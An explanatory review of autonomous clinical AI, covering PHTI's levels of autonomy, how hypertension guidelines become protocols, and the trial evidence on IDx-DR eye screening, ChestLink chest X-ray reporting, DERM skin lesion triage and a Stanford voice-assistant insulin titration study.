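# Trials of AI acting without a physician in clinical care: the tasks tried, the guidelines followed and the safety evidence

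## What it means for AI to act on its own in medicine

Autonomous clinical AI is software whose decisions about a patient's care, such as a diagnosis, a dose change or a prescription, take effect without a clinician approving each one. Most medical software is decision support, which advises a clinician who then makes the decision. A language model that drafts treatment plans for a doctor to sign is decision support, however sophisticated it is. Even very simple software can be autonomous, such as a twenty-line program that raises a drug dose by itself.

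The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, uses an advisory tool. According to an article from the health-technology conference HLTH (2025), it predicts how likely a patient is to get high blood pressure under control and shows the clinician combinations of drug and dose to consider. Nolan (2026) reported in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn of patient risks* that Utah went further in January 2026 with a pilot in which software renews some prescriptions without a doctor.

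High blood pressure, or hypertension, is a fairly good example of why people want AI to act on its own in medicine. About 120 million American adults have it, and the drugs are effective and mostly cheap. Yet only one in four patients has it under control, according to a February 2026 report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates digital health products. *Updates in the 2025 AHA/ACC Hypertension Guideline* (Brown, Clark and Jones, 2026) puts the figure at one in five. Much of the trouble is follow-up. Patients need a check every month or so until their pressure comes down, but primary care is short of staff, and a pharmacist interviewed for the American Pharmacists Association's *BP control is a team effort* said that patients often go months without an adjustment. The other motive is cost. Brown and colleagues estimate that cardiovascular disease, to which hypertension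 contributes heavily, cost over $400 billion in care and lost productivity in 2020–2021. However, PHTI warns that under today's payment rules clinical AI could just as well increase spending, as Shryock (2026) reports in *How should health care pay for clinical AI?*

One objection to autonomous AI is that it may be unsafe, as the physicians in Nolan's article warned. Some critics would limit autonomy to narrow, low-risk tasks, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, and others ask whether such systems need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. Another concern is who would be liable for a mistake. PHTI notes that medical technology has mostly operated under the liability of the clinician in charge. An autonomous system may have no such clinician, so the developer might have to take on the liability.

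### Levels of autonomy

PHTI's report came out of a November 2025 workshop with health systems, insurers, developers and federal agencies. It sorts clinical AI into four levels, using blood pressure prescribing as the example. The last column below shows the result of applying the test of who has to agree to each level.

| Level | What happens in blood pressure care | Must a clinician agree first? |
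|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | A device displays blood pressure trends; the clinician reviews them and decides on any change of drug | Yes |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | The software recommends a change of drug, or flags readings that are out of range | Yes |
| 3. Supervised autonomy | The software tells the patient to change the dose, using an approved algorithm; clinicians step in only if readings cross a safety threshold | No |
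| 4. Full autonomy | The software starts and adjusts prescriptions with no clinician overseeing it | No |

On PHTI's scale, autonomous clinical AI begins at Level 3. When PHTI published the scale, most products on the market were at Level 1 or 2, and it listed Level 4 for blood pressure as hypothetical.

The scale is useful but a bit coarse, because two things change at once between Levels 3 and 4. At Level 4 the software can start a drug, where before it could only adjust one, and it is no longer supervised. A system could instead start new drugs under close supervision, or renew old ones under none, and neither has an obvious place in the table. So for any real system, it helps to consider separately what it does and who supervises it.

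At Level 2, a doctor who approves 200 recommendations in an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each. This still counts as decision support under the definition, but the doctor's approval may benefit the patient very little.

Some people at the workshop suggested that software could move up the levels as medical residents do, gaining independence as it shows competence. One weakness of the analogy is that a developer can replace the underlying model overnight after the software has earned trust, whereas a resident remains the same person.

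### Review and escalation

Clinicians can check an AI system's decisions in three ways. In prior review, a clinician checks each decision before it takes effect. A system that works this way is decision support, even if its developer plans to drop the review later. In retrospective review of every case, a clinician checks each decision after it takes effect. In retrospective review of a sample, most decisions are never checked.

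A later check protects patients less when the treatment can do harm quickly. If a reviewer finds a wrong blood pressure pill after two days, there is usually time to correct it, but a wrong dose of insulin can hurt someone within hours. Checking every case afterwards spares patients the wait, but it takes about as much clinician time as checking beforehand, so it doesn't ease the staff shortage.

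Reviewing a random sample of decisions saves labour and is good for estimating how often common errors occur, but it is poor at catching rare ones quickly. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a week and two of them are dangerous. A reviewer who checks a random 5% has about one chance in ten of seeing at least one of the two. After ten weeks, the chance of having caught at least one dangerous decision is roughly 64%, and by then the system has made twenty. For chatbots, where a single patient can generate hundreds of messages, PHTI assumes in its report that humans cannot review each action, and it expects other AI systems to do part of the monitoring.

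Escalation, which works alongside all of these, means the system hands a case to a human because the case is outside its limits, uncertain or urgent. ICT&health reports that typical triggers in prescription renewal are a missing laboratory test or a newly reported symptom. PHTI's report also proposes minimum safety floors, meaning fixed thresholds for escalation with extra protection for high-risk patients, which tighten if harmful events become more common. Escalation only works for problems the system detects. If software misreads a medication list and so misses a conflict between two drugs, it will not escalate the case because of that conflict. Reviewers therefore need to look at the cases the system did not escalate as well as those it did.

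### From a guideline to a protocol

A clinical guideline is a published set of recommendations on what to do for patients who meet stated conditions. A protocol turns a guideline into exact instructions, with thresholds, doses, intervals and stopping rules. People who aren't physicians already work from protocols. According to PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, runs a remote hypertension programme that uses home readings and algorithm-driven care pathways. Its patient navigators have no clinical licence and work under oversight. In a programme like this, no doctor performs some of the steps that could be automated.

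The *2025 AHA/ACC Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation and Management of High Blood Pressure in Adults* (Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2025) is the current American guideline for hypertension, written for the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology. It recommends that adults with hypertension but no cardiovascular disease start medication when their average systolic pressure (the upper number) is at least 130 millimetres of mercury, if they have diabetes, chronic kidney disease or a ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 7.5%. The example below shows this recommendation being turned into a protocol for treatment with lisinopril, a common and inexpensive drug.

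| Part | What the guideline supplies | What the protocol writer still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The average of at least two readings on at least two occasions; diabetes, kidney disease, or risk from the PREVENT calculator, which covers ages 30 to 79 | Which devices count, and how old a reading or blood test may be |
| Threshold | Average systolic pressure of 130 or more | What to do when home and clinic readings disagree |
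| Action | A first-line drug, with higher doses or further drugs as needed; for lisinopril, 10 to 40 mg once a day | Which drug, and the size of each step: say 10 mg, then 20, then 40 |
| Exceptions | No lisinopril for anyone who is pregnant or planning to be, who has had angioedema (a dangerous swelling) on this type of drug, or who takes certain related drugs | How to find these things out, and what to do with "don't know" |
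| Recheck | Blood pressure monthly until control; blood tests for kidney function and salts two to four weeks after a start or a dose change | The potassium level that stops the drug, and whether a missed test freezes the dose |

For example, a 58-year-old man has diabetes, healthy kidneys and an average blood pressure of 136/84. Diabetes qualifies him for treatment without a risk calculation, 136 is over the threshold, and no exception applies, so he starts on 10 mg. Three weeks later his blood test is normal. After a month he averages 133, so his dose is raised to 20 mg under the protocol. This is titration, which means changing a dose step by step until the patient reaches a target or side effects prevent further changes. A month later he is at 127, below the goal of 130, and the monthly checks end. None of these steps seems to need a physician, and a fairly simple program could carry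 them out.

Guidelines become harder to follow when someone tries to turn them into a program, because the programmer has to resolve inconsistencies that a doctor reads past without noticing. Jones and colleagues define stage 2 hypertension as 140 or more systolic *or* 90 or more diastolic (the lower number), but they recommend starting stage 2 patients on two drugs at 140 *and* 90. A patient at 150/75 therefore has stage 2 hypertension but isn't covered by the wording of the treatment recommendation. For the milder stage 1, the formal recommendation is that a single drug is reasonable, while the accompanying text favours two for some high-risk patients.

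The choice of guideline also affects treatment. Under the American guideline, the man at 136/84 gets a drug straight away. According to the comparison table in *How the Latest Guidelines Are Changing the Diagnostic and Therapeutic Landscape*, the European Society of Cardiology would have him try three months of lifestyle changes first, and the European Society of Hypertension would not medicate someone like him until 140/90. All three count as guideline-based care. The choice of measuring device is also disputed. PHTI welcomes the FDA's 2025 clearance of a cuffless blood pressure monitor in its report, because more advanced AI needs continuous data, but Jones and colleagues recommend against using cuffless devices to diagnose or manage hypertension.

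### Where judgement comes in

Better drafting could fix some of those gaps, but others come from the patients. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their guideline is meant for "most, but not all, circumstances" and "should not replace clinical judgment".

The same illness can be a reason to prescribe a drug and also make that drug riskier. For a patient with diabetes and damaged kidneys that leak protein, lisinopril or a related drug is recommended because it slows the damage. But the kidney disease also makes the drug more likely to raise potassium to a dangerous level. The drug also causes an early drop in measured kidney function, but a drop of up to 30% is expected and is no reason to stop treatment. A cautious programmer who wrote the rule "stop if kidney function falls" would take the drug away from the people it protects most.

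Missing data is probably a more common problem. A record with no mention of angioedema may mean that the patient never had it, or that nobody asked. If the protocol treats a blank as a "no", it will sometimes give the drug to a patient who has had angioedema. If it escalates every blank, it may escalate nearly everyone.

Some patients refuse the drug, or don't take it and don't say so. Up to half of people on blood pressure medication are not taking it as prescribed after a year. If a reading is still high after a month, the drug may have failed or the patient may not be taking it, and raising the dose makes sense only in the first case. Jones and colleagues therefore want each follow-up to check whether the patient is taking the medicine as well as how the pressure has responded. Software can ask, but it is harder to write rules for judging whether the answer is honest, or for what to do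 when a patient has thought it over and would rather not take the drug.

A commentary by European kidney specialists points out that the guideline calls for shared decisions for frail patients and those near the end of life, and gives no strict cut-offs. The European Society of Hypertension, by contrast, has separate instructions for four age ranges. So some of the judgement that seems impossible to reduce to rules may only seem so because one committee left out rules that another wrote down.

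### Four terms for reading the trials

Suppose a system handles 1,000 patients, of whom 100 need to see a doctor. It escalates 90 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 who don't.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the problem whom the system escalates, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the problem whom it does not escalate, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. A third of the 135 escalations are still unnecessary, because people without the problem far outnumber those with it.

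Concordance is the share of cases in which the AI and a clinician reach the same decision. If the clinician judged all 1,000 patients correctly, concordance is 945 out of 1,000, or 94.5%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that never escalated anybody would score 90%. It would agree with the clinician on the 900 healthy patients and miss everyone who needed help. Concordance also treats the clinician as the standard, so when the two disagree, it cannot be used to tell which was wrong.

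A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new approach is worse than the existing one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose the margin is five percentage points, and usual care brings the condition under control in 60% of patients while the AI does so in 58%. If the statistical uncertainty puts the true difference somewhere between four points worse and no difference, the AI passes, although it may well be slightly worse. If the trial was small and the range runs from seven points worse to three points better, the AI fails with the same 58%, though it would pass with a margin of ten points.

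## Reading images: diabetic eye disease, normal chest X-rays and skin lesions

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI system it had allowed to make a diagnosis in any field of medicine. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. Its developer has since renamed it LumineticsCore, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, a 2026 review. Its job is much smaller than treating high blood pressure, because it only checks four photographs for one disease and never chooses a drug.

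The case for automating it is much the same, though. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that more than 24,000 Americans lose vision to retinopathy each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. With IDx-DR, a primary care office can do the exam on site, even if nobody there can read a retinal photograph.

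### From camera to referral

In the trial that led to the authorisation, an operator from the clinic's staff photographed each eye twice, once centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and once on the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. A first algorithm checked within seconds whether the pictures were good enough. If they weren't, the operator tried again. After three failed attempts, the operator widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and could try three more times. About a quarter of patients needed the drops.

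Once there are four usable pictures, a second algorithm checks them with separate detectors for the typical signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It combines the detectors' outputs into one result, either "more than mild" disease detected or not detected. If the pictures never become good enough, the only output is "insufficient quality".

The cut-off at "more than mild" matches the American Academy of Ophthalmology's guideline, which recommends that people with no retinopathy or mild retinopathy have their eyes checked again in a year. People with moderate retinopathy need more frequent follow-up, and people with anything worse, or with swelling at the centre of the retina, need an immediate evaluation. So a positive result means referral to an eye specialist, who examines the patient and decides about treatment. If the result was a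 false alarm, the specialist will find that out, and the patient will have made an unnecessary visit. A negative result means another test in a year, and no specialist sees the patient in the meantime.

### The pivotal trial

The developer, then called IDx, paid for the trial, and the FDA gave input on its design. Ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy between January and July 2017. The operators had never photographed an eye before and got four hours of training. An outside contractor kept the software locked, so the company could not adjust it or see the results while the trial ran.

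For the reference standard, certified photographers then took stereoscopic photographs of the same patients, covering more than twice as much of the retina as the software's images, plus a scan that measures the retina's thickness. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing the software's output. This was a harder test for the software than agreeing with one doctor about the same image, because the readers had much better pictures.

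Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software flagged 173 of them. After the planned statistical adjustments, Abràmoff and colleagues put sensitivity at 87.2% and specificity at 90.7%, against goals of 85% and 82.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the goal, and the formal test was only whether sensitivity exceeded 75%.

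The results are more reassuring when broken down by severity. The photographs showed sight-threatening disease in 38 people, and the software flagged 37 of them, including all 16 with the most advanced form. If swelling visible only on the thickness scan is also counted, it flagged 47 of 51. Nearly all of the 25 people it missed had moderate disease, for which the guideline recommends closer follow-up rather than immediate evaluation. Human examiners also miss many cases. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists using ophthalmoscopes caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard, though these studies did not test the software on the same patients.

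The trial also gives an idea of how much to discount laboratory results. An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the trial's stricter reference standard, photographs taken by novices and less selected group of patients.

The 87.2% sensitivity also excludes 33 patients whose pictures the software could not read. They made up about 4% of those with a graded reference exam, and ten of them had more than mild disease. If a clinic refers everyone with unreadable pictures, it catches 183 of the 208 patients with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 88%. If it sends them home, it catches 173, or 83%.

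A negative result doesn't rule out other eye diseases, either. Six of the 11 participants with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, got a negative result, as did 13 of the 26 with possible early signs of macular degeneration. The software wasn't designed to detect these diseases, but a patient who has just had an "eye exam" might not know that.

### What happened in clinics

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports ACCESS, a randomised trial of whether patients completed an eye exam and acted on the result. It enrolled 164 patients aged 8 to 21. One group had the AI exam during a visit to their diabetes clinic. The other got a referral to an eye doctor and a scripted talk about why the exam mattered. All 81 patients in the AI group completed an exam, compared with 18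 of 82 in the referral group within six months.

The design made this large difference likely, because patients in the AI group had their eyes photographed while they were already at the clinic. Follow-up among the flagged patients is more informative. Of the 25 patients the software flagged, 16 saw an eye doctor within six months and nine did not, even though they got their results immediately. Many of the 25 were probably false alarms. A retina specialist's review of the images gave an estimated sensitivity of 100% and specificity of 78.9%, which implies that about ten of them had the disease and 15 did not. The FDA had not cleared the system for patients this young.

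Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, tested whether the software saves specialists' time. They randomised 105 clinic days at an eye clinic in Bangladesh that had three specialists and far more patients than it could see. On intervention days, eligible patients with diabetes could go home after a negative AI result. On control days, everyone waited for a specialist regardless of the result. The clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour on intervention days, compared with 1.14 on control days, an increase of 40%.

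The whole gain came from 331 patients who never saw a specialist. Specialists worked at the same pace in both arms, about 1.12 patients with diabetes an hour, though the study patients they saw on AI days were more complex. The product closed cases in Bangladesh, whereas in an American primary care office it refers patients. Measured against human graders, it had a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 84.0%. At that accuracy, roughly six of the 331 would have gone home with disease the software had missed. This trial and ACCESS both list the developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, among their author affiliations.

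Results from routine use are less clear-cut. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, published in January 2026, compares the software with an ophthalmologist's examination. Among patients with a readable image, its sensitivity for severe retinopathy was 94.4% and its specificity 90.5%. Including patients with no image or an unreadable one lowered every figure.

The developer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, another 2026 review. The developer also takes on liability by contract in place of the clinician. PHTI expected that developers of autonomous systems might have to do this, but the review calls the arrangement exceptional. None of the three trials measured whether the AI saves patients' sight, and the Croatian roadmap notes that most evidence on AI screening for retinopathy concerns accuracy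 rather than patient outcomes.

### ChestLink: signing off normal X-rays

In American primary care, IDx-DR mostly adds an exam that the patient might otherwise have skipped. Other systems, including ChestLink, remove a specialist's review that the patient would otherwise have had. ChestLink is made by Oxipit, a Lithuanian company that the medical imaging firm Sectra bought in April 2026. The system launched in 2022 with a class IIb European CE mark for autonomous use, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*.

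If ChestLink is highly confident that an adult chest X-ray shows nothing abnormal, it writes and signs off a normal report without a radiologist seeing the image, according to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. All other X-rays go to a radiologist. Oxipit tuned the software heavily towards sensitivity so that it would pass very few abnormal X-rays as normal. As a result, it leaves most normal X-rays to the radiologist.

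Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*, tested ChestLink on 9,579 X-rays of primary care patients in Oulu, Finland. Radiologists had already reported them all in 2019 and 2020, so nobody's care depended on the software. ChestLink correctly cleared 1,692 X-rays, which was 17.7% of the total and 36.4% of the normal ones. It wrongly cleared nine, giving a sensitivity of 99.8%. Of those nine, four showed a slightly enlarged heart, four a faint cloudiness in the lung that might have been mild pneumonia, and one a little fluid around the lung.

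This figure depends a good deal on how the researchers settled disagreements. ChestLink had cleared 156 X-rays on which the original radiologist had reported something abnormal. Two radiologists who co-wrote the study reviewed these and judged 147 of the findings insignificant. If all 156 had counted as misses, sensitivity would have been about 97%. Many of the 147 decisions are surely right, since a healed rib fracture, for example, needs no treatment. But the two radiologists also classed any finding visible only from the side as insignificant, because ChestLink analysed only frontal images at the time. They had no CT scans or later records to check against, and one of their co-authors worked for Oxipit.

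*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) is an external evaluation done in Denmark. HealthDay's *AI Has High Sensitivity for Abnormal Chest Radiographs* gives the results. The software caught 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' own reports, and 99.8% of critical findings, compared with 93.5%. But it would have saved little work, because the 28% of normal X-rays it could have reported made up only 7.8% of all X-rays. Among outpatients the share was 11.6%, according to a press release from RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America. Oxipit advertises that ChestLink may automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting. The Finnish result is at the low end of that range, and the Danish result is well below it.

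The number of misses also doesn't show how serious each one is. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* covers a later study by Plesner, who set an AI tool to three levels of sensitivity. The tool cleared 24.5% of unremarkable X-rays at 99.9% sensitivity and 52.7% at 98%. But its mistakes were, on average, potentially more serious for the patient than the radiologists'. Plesner's explanation is that radiologists consider why the patient came in when they read an X-ray, and the AI doesn't. For example, a radiologist who knows that the patient has been coughing blood will look harder at a faint shadow.

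All of these studies used X-rays that radiologists had already reported. *AI as a Medical Device for autonomous reporting of chest radiographs*, by Kale, Vadera and colleagues, did the same in a much larger study of 82,761 X-rays from Birmingham, England, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. Such studies can measure how often the software is wrong, but not what happens to a patient when it wrongly reports an X-ray as normal, because a radiologist's report had already gone out in each case.

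Oxipit's *UKIO 2025 reflections* (2025), an account of a panel at a British imaging conference, acknowledges that the UK's rules on medical radiation don't currently permit autonomous reporting unless certain conditions hold, such as having a radiologist who can sign off the automatic report, backed by quality checks. But if a radiologist signs each report before it goes out, ChestLink is decision support. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technology, assessed chest X-ray software in 2023. Hugh Harvey, who runs a digital health consultancy, told AuntMinnieEurope in *Doubts cast over clinical use of AI to analyze chest x-rays* that the findings were no surprise given the lack of prospective evaluations. In January 2026 the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* called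 for a national system to monitor AI tools after deployment and a national deliberation on liability.

### DERM: discharging patients with benign skin lesions

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, goes further than ChestLink because it can end a patient's referral. In England, family doctors refer people with suspicious moles and other skin lesions to an urgent pathway, which should diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days. More than 650,000 people used it in 2023/24, and 120,000 of them waited more than 28 days for an answer, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) reports that only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer. If software could clear even some of the rest, dermatologists would have more time for people who are ill.

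A photographer or healthcare assistant takes a picture of the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM then assigns one of seven labels, from melanoma to benign. If a lesion has features of several types, DERM assigns the most dangerous one that crosses its threshold, even if another is more likely. If DERM labels all of a patient's lesions benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway, with the results and advice to monitor them. Otherwise a hospital dermatologist reviews the case. About a quarter of lesions on the pathway are ineligible for DERM, for instance because hair covers them or they are on the palms or soles.

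DERM got a British class IIa certification in June 2022. In February 2025 it got a European class III mark, which Skin Analytics' *DERM makes medical history* describes as the first legal authorisation for AI to make clinical decisions on skin cancer without oversight. A version for ordinary smartphones, meant for places such as pharmacies, followed in June 2026, according to HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care* (2026).

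The best evidence on what a human reviewer adds comes from two NHS hospital trusts that used DERM in 2021 and 2022. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports that a dermatologist working with Skin Analytics checked every case that DERM had marked for discharge, although the certification didn't require it. Across both trusts and two versions of the software, the reviewers overturned 1,317 of 3,344 discharges (39%). Hospital doctors found 12 cancers among the overturned cases, all in cases assessed by the older version. They found none among the 734 overturned cases assessed by the newer version.

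On these numbers the reviewers look very cautious, since they sent on about 110 people for every cancer. Critics, however, pointed to possible bias in the data. Skin Analytics staff were among the authors, and the accuracy figures cover only the 8,571 lesions with a confirmed outcome, from a service that saw 14,500 cases. *Response*, the authors' reply, accepts that the criticism was partly correct about attrition, because the cases that dropped out may differ from those that stayed, but says this didn't substantially undermine the results. It adds that later monitoring across 11 NHS sites still met their sensitivity targets. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 poster also written by company staff, reports sensitivities between 94.6% and 98.1% depending on the type of lesion.

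Dermatologists in Greater Manchester published a more worrying study in June 2026. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at their trust, starting in November 2024. A dermatologist there still checks every discharge that DERM proposes. The reviewers looked at 519 lesions, including 208 whose images were unsuitable for DERM. Of the other 311, they discharged 231 and sent 80 to a clinic. Four of the 80 were cancers that DERM had labelled benign: three basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, and one squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread. That 5% cancer rate is close to the 6% for the whole pathway, so these reviewers were much better at picking out the right cases than those in the earlier study.

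Earnshaw and colleagues also compared DERM with dermatologists on lesions that were biopsied. DERM had higher sensitivity (95.3% against 88.5%) but far lower specificity (21% against 61%). Both figures are weak evidence of how DERM would perform alone, because most lesions that looked harmless were never biopsied. There may also have been more missed cancers than the four found, because nobody biopsied the 231 people whom the reviewers discharged.

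### Why a missed case can matter more

Suppose 1,000 people with suspicious lesions go through DERM, and 60 of them have cancer. At a sensitivity of 95%, which the reviewers working for NICE used in an estimate, and a specificity of 42%, from the company's economic model, DERM would send on 57 of the 60 people with cancer and 545 of the 940 without. It would discharge the other 398, three of whom have cancer.

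In one sense that is an excellent result, because more than 99% of the discharges are correct. Skin Analytics advertises 99.8% accuracy in ruling out cancer, which is probably a figure of this kind. Such figures, like concordance, look high partly because so few of the patients have the disease. For the three patients who were wrongly discharged, it matters more whether anyone will check them again.

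NICE's reviewers estimated that having a dermatologist check the 398 before they leave raises sensitivity to about 98%, so about one cancer is missed rather than three. Skin Analytics charges £17 per reading, so the 398 checks would cost about £6,800, or roughly £3,400 for each additional cancer found. This excludes the cost of the hospital's time spent on healthy people whom the reviewer sends on to be safe.

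If 1,000 people with diabetes take the IDx-DR test, 240 of them have more than mild retinopathy and sensitivity is 87%, the software misses 31 of the 240, ten times as many as in the skin example. But under the guideline, those 31 are tested again in a year. If the second test is as sensitive as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, it misses about four of them.

| | Eye screening | Skin, software alone | Skin, dermatologist checks discharges |
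|---|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 240 | 60 | 60 |
| Missed at first | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| Next planned look | Same test in a year | None | None |
| Missed after that | About 4 | 3 | 1 |

The eye column looks a bit better than it should, because software that misses a lesion outside the photograph will probably miss it again next year, and fewer than half of patients keep to the screening schedule. Still, there is a schedule, and the software rarely misses severe disease. The three people with skin cancer were told by letter that the lesion was benign, so they have to notice for themselves that it is changing. If the cancer is a melanoma, the delay can let it reach a later stage, which makes the outcome much worse.

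So the number of missed cases is a poor guide to how safe a system is. It would make sense to require higher sensitivity from a system that closes cases than from one that repeats its test every year, or to require a check on discharged patients some months later.

### What NICE now asks of DERM

NICE's draft guidance of August 2024, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research before the NHS used DERM. After challenges to the process, a panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's own framework for early assessments, which would have led to a recommendation. The final guidance of May 2025 therefore allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while Skin Analytics gathers evidence. The panel considered the same evidence as the committee, but under a rule that tolerates more uncertainty. In that evidence, DERM seemed to miss no more cancers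 than dermatologists do and might halve referrals to them.

The guidance asks for regular monitoring of DERM's performance. It doesn't require human review for everyone, but asks for extra safeguards, including a clinician's review, "when necessary". A clinician must always review cases in people with black or brown skin, because there is so little data on them. In one of the main studies no participants had black skin, and in another 1% did. NHS England advises hospitals to start with a second reader for all patients and move to autonomous use once there is "local confidence", but doesn't say how many cases that should take.

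These obligations are weaker than they may sound. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* points out that the measures to reduce risk are guidance, which hospitals can weigh locally, and that only the company has a duty to generate evidence. In March 2026 NICE revised its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025). A direct comparison of accuracy between DERM and dermatologists working from photographs is now supporting evidence, no longer "essential" for the final decision. But NICE now asks for data both from DERM working alone and from DERM with a human reviewer, the comparison that would help most in deciding whether the reviewer can be removed.

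Earnshaw and colleagues think it may be too early for that. Four cancers at one trust are not many, and three were of the least dangerous kind. But according to the same study, DERM spared only about a fifth of patients an appointment with a dermatologist, and did so with the reviewers still in place. Dropping the review would mainly save hospitals the reviewers' time and the appointments that reviewers order.

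### How much of this is following a guideline?

IDx-DR itself applies very little of the guideline. The guideline supplies the cut-off and the one-year interval, and people built both into the process before any patient was tested. The system then follows a single rule, which is to refer patients who test positive and retest those who test negative in a year. The version in the pivotal trial doesn't separate moderate from severe disease, although the guideline treats them differently, so the eye specialist has to work out how urgent each case is.

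The family doctor applies NICE's criteria for urgent referral before DERM analyses any images. Each label DERM assigns then leads to an action that the company has agreed with the local clinical team. ChestLink makes almost no use of guidelines. It reports that an X-ray looks normal, and the doctor who ordered it still has to decide what to do about the patient's symptoms, such as a cough.

The difficult part of all three tasks is recognising what the image shows, and the eligibility rules exclude many of the awkward cases. IDx-DR is not for people with known retinopathy, and ChestLink signs off only X-rays of adults taken standing up. Someone raising a dose of lisinopril has to decide what to do if the patient has kidney disease, has skipped the last blood test or would rather not be treated. The imaging software makes none of these decisions, so a sensitivity of 99% on chest X-rays is almost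 no evidence of whether software could make them.

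## Adjusting drug doses: insulin, heart failure and transplant medicine

Like blood pressure pills, long-acting insulin needs titration. Many people with type 2 diabetes inject it once a day to control their blood sugar overnight and between meals. It is one of the easier drugs to adjust because a reading before breakfast each day shows whether the dose is about right. But Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, report that American clinicians typically change the dose at clinic visits three to six months apart, and that most people on insulin take a dose that doesn't control their blood sugar.

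Several earlier studies had found that patients can safely adjust their own insulin by following set instructions, although they need teaching and someone to check that they are doing it properly. Some health systems use nurses and pharmacists for this. Nayak and colleagues at Stanford University tested whether a smart speaker could do it.

### The Stanford insulin trial

The trial ran at four Stanford primary care clinics in 2021 and 2022. It followed 32 adults with diabetes for eight weeks, 16 in each group. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, averaged 9.6%. The researchers count anything above 8% as poor control.

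One group got an Amazon smart speaker running software the researchers had written. Before a patient could use it, the clinician who managed their diabetes used a website to choose a protocol that specified a starting dose, a target range for blood sugar before breakfast, a maximum dose and instructions for changing the dose. Each day the patient talked to the speaker for about two minutes, reporting recent blood sugar readings and insulin use, and the software then gave an updated dose.

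The dosing part involved no machine learning. It applied fixed rules based on the algorithms of two American endocrinology societies, so the same answers always produced the same dose. If a patient's readings are above her target range and she has been taking her insulin as instructed, the software can raise her dose, but if she has skipped injections, it won't do so until she meets its adherence criteria. One emergency rule lowers the dose if her blood sugar falls too low, and another covers very high blood sugar. The software can't exceed the maximum dose, so if that is too low for her, her clinician has to change the maximum.

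No clinician approved the individual dose changes, so this was autonomous clinical AI, at about Level 3 on PHTI's scale. But the software had almost no discretion, and the AI was used mainly to hold the conversation. Nayak told Healio (2023) that the idea was "making a clinical decision in real time, following a physician-prescribed protocol".

Clinicians could see all the data as it came in and could override the software by changing a patient's protocol. Within eight weeks, they did this once each for four of the 16 patients, even though the original plan came from the patient's own clinician. Three of the changes were to settings such as the target range or the maximum dose, and one was a dose increase.

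Patients in the comparison group had usual care, with their clinicians adjusting the insulin. They recorded their readings and doses in an online log. They also got a smart speaker, but it only reminded them to complete the log.

| Over eight weeks | Voice assistant | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the optimal dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| People with blood sugar at goal | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
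| Average change in blood sugar before breakfast | Down 46 mg/dL | Up 23 mg/dL |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Insulin adherence, from patients' own reports | 83% | 50% |
| Average visits to a diabetes professional | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Episodes of mild low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |
| Episodes of severe low blood sugar | 0 | 0 |

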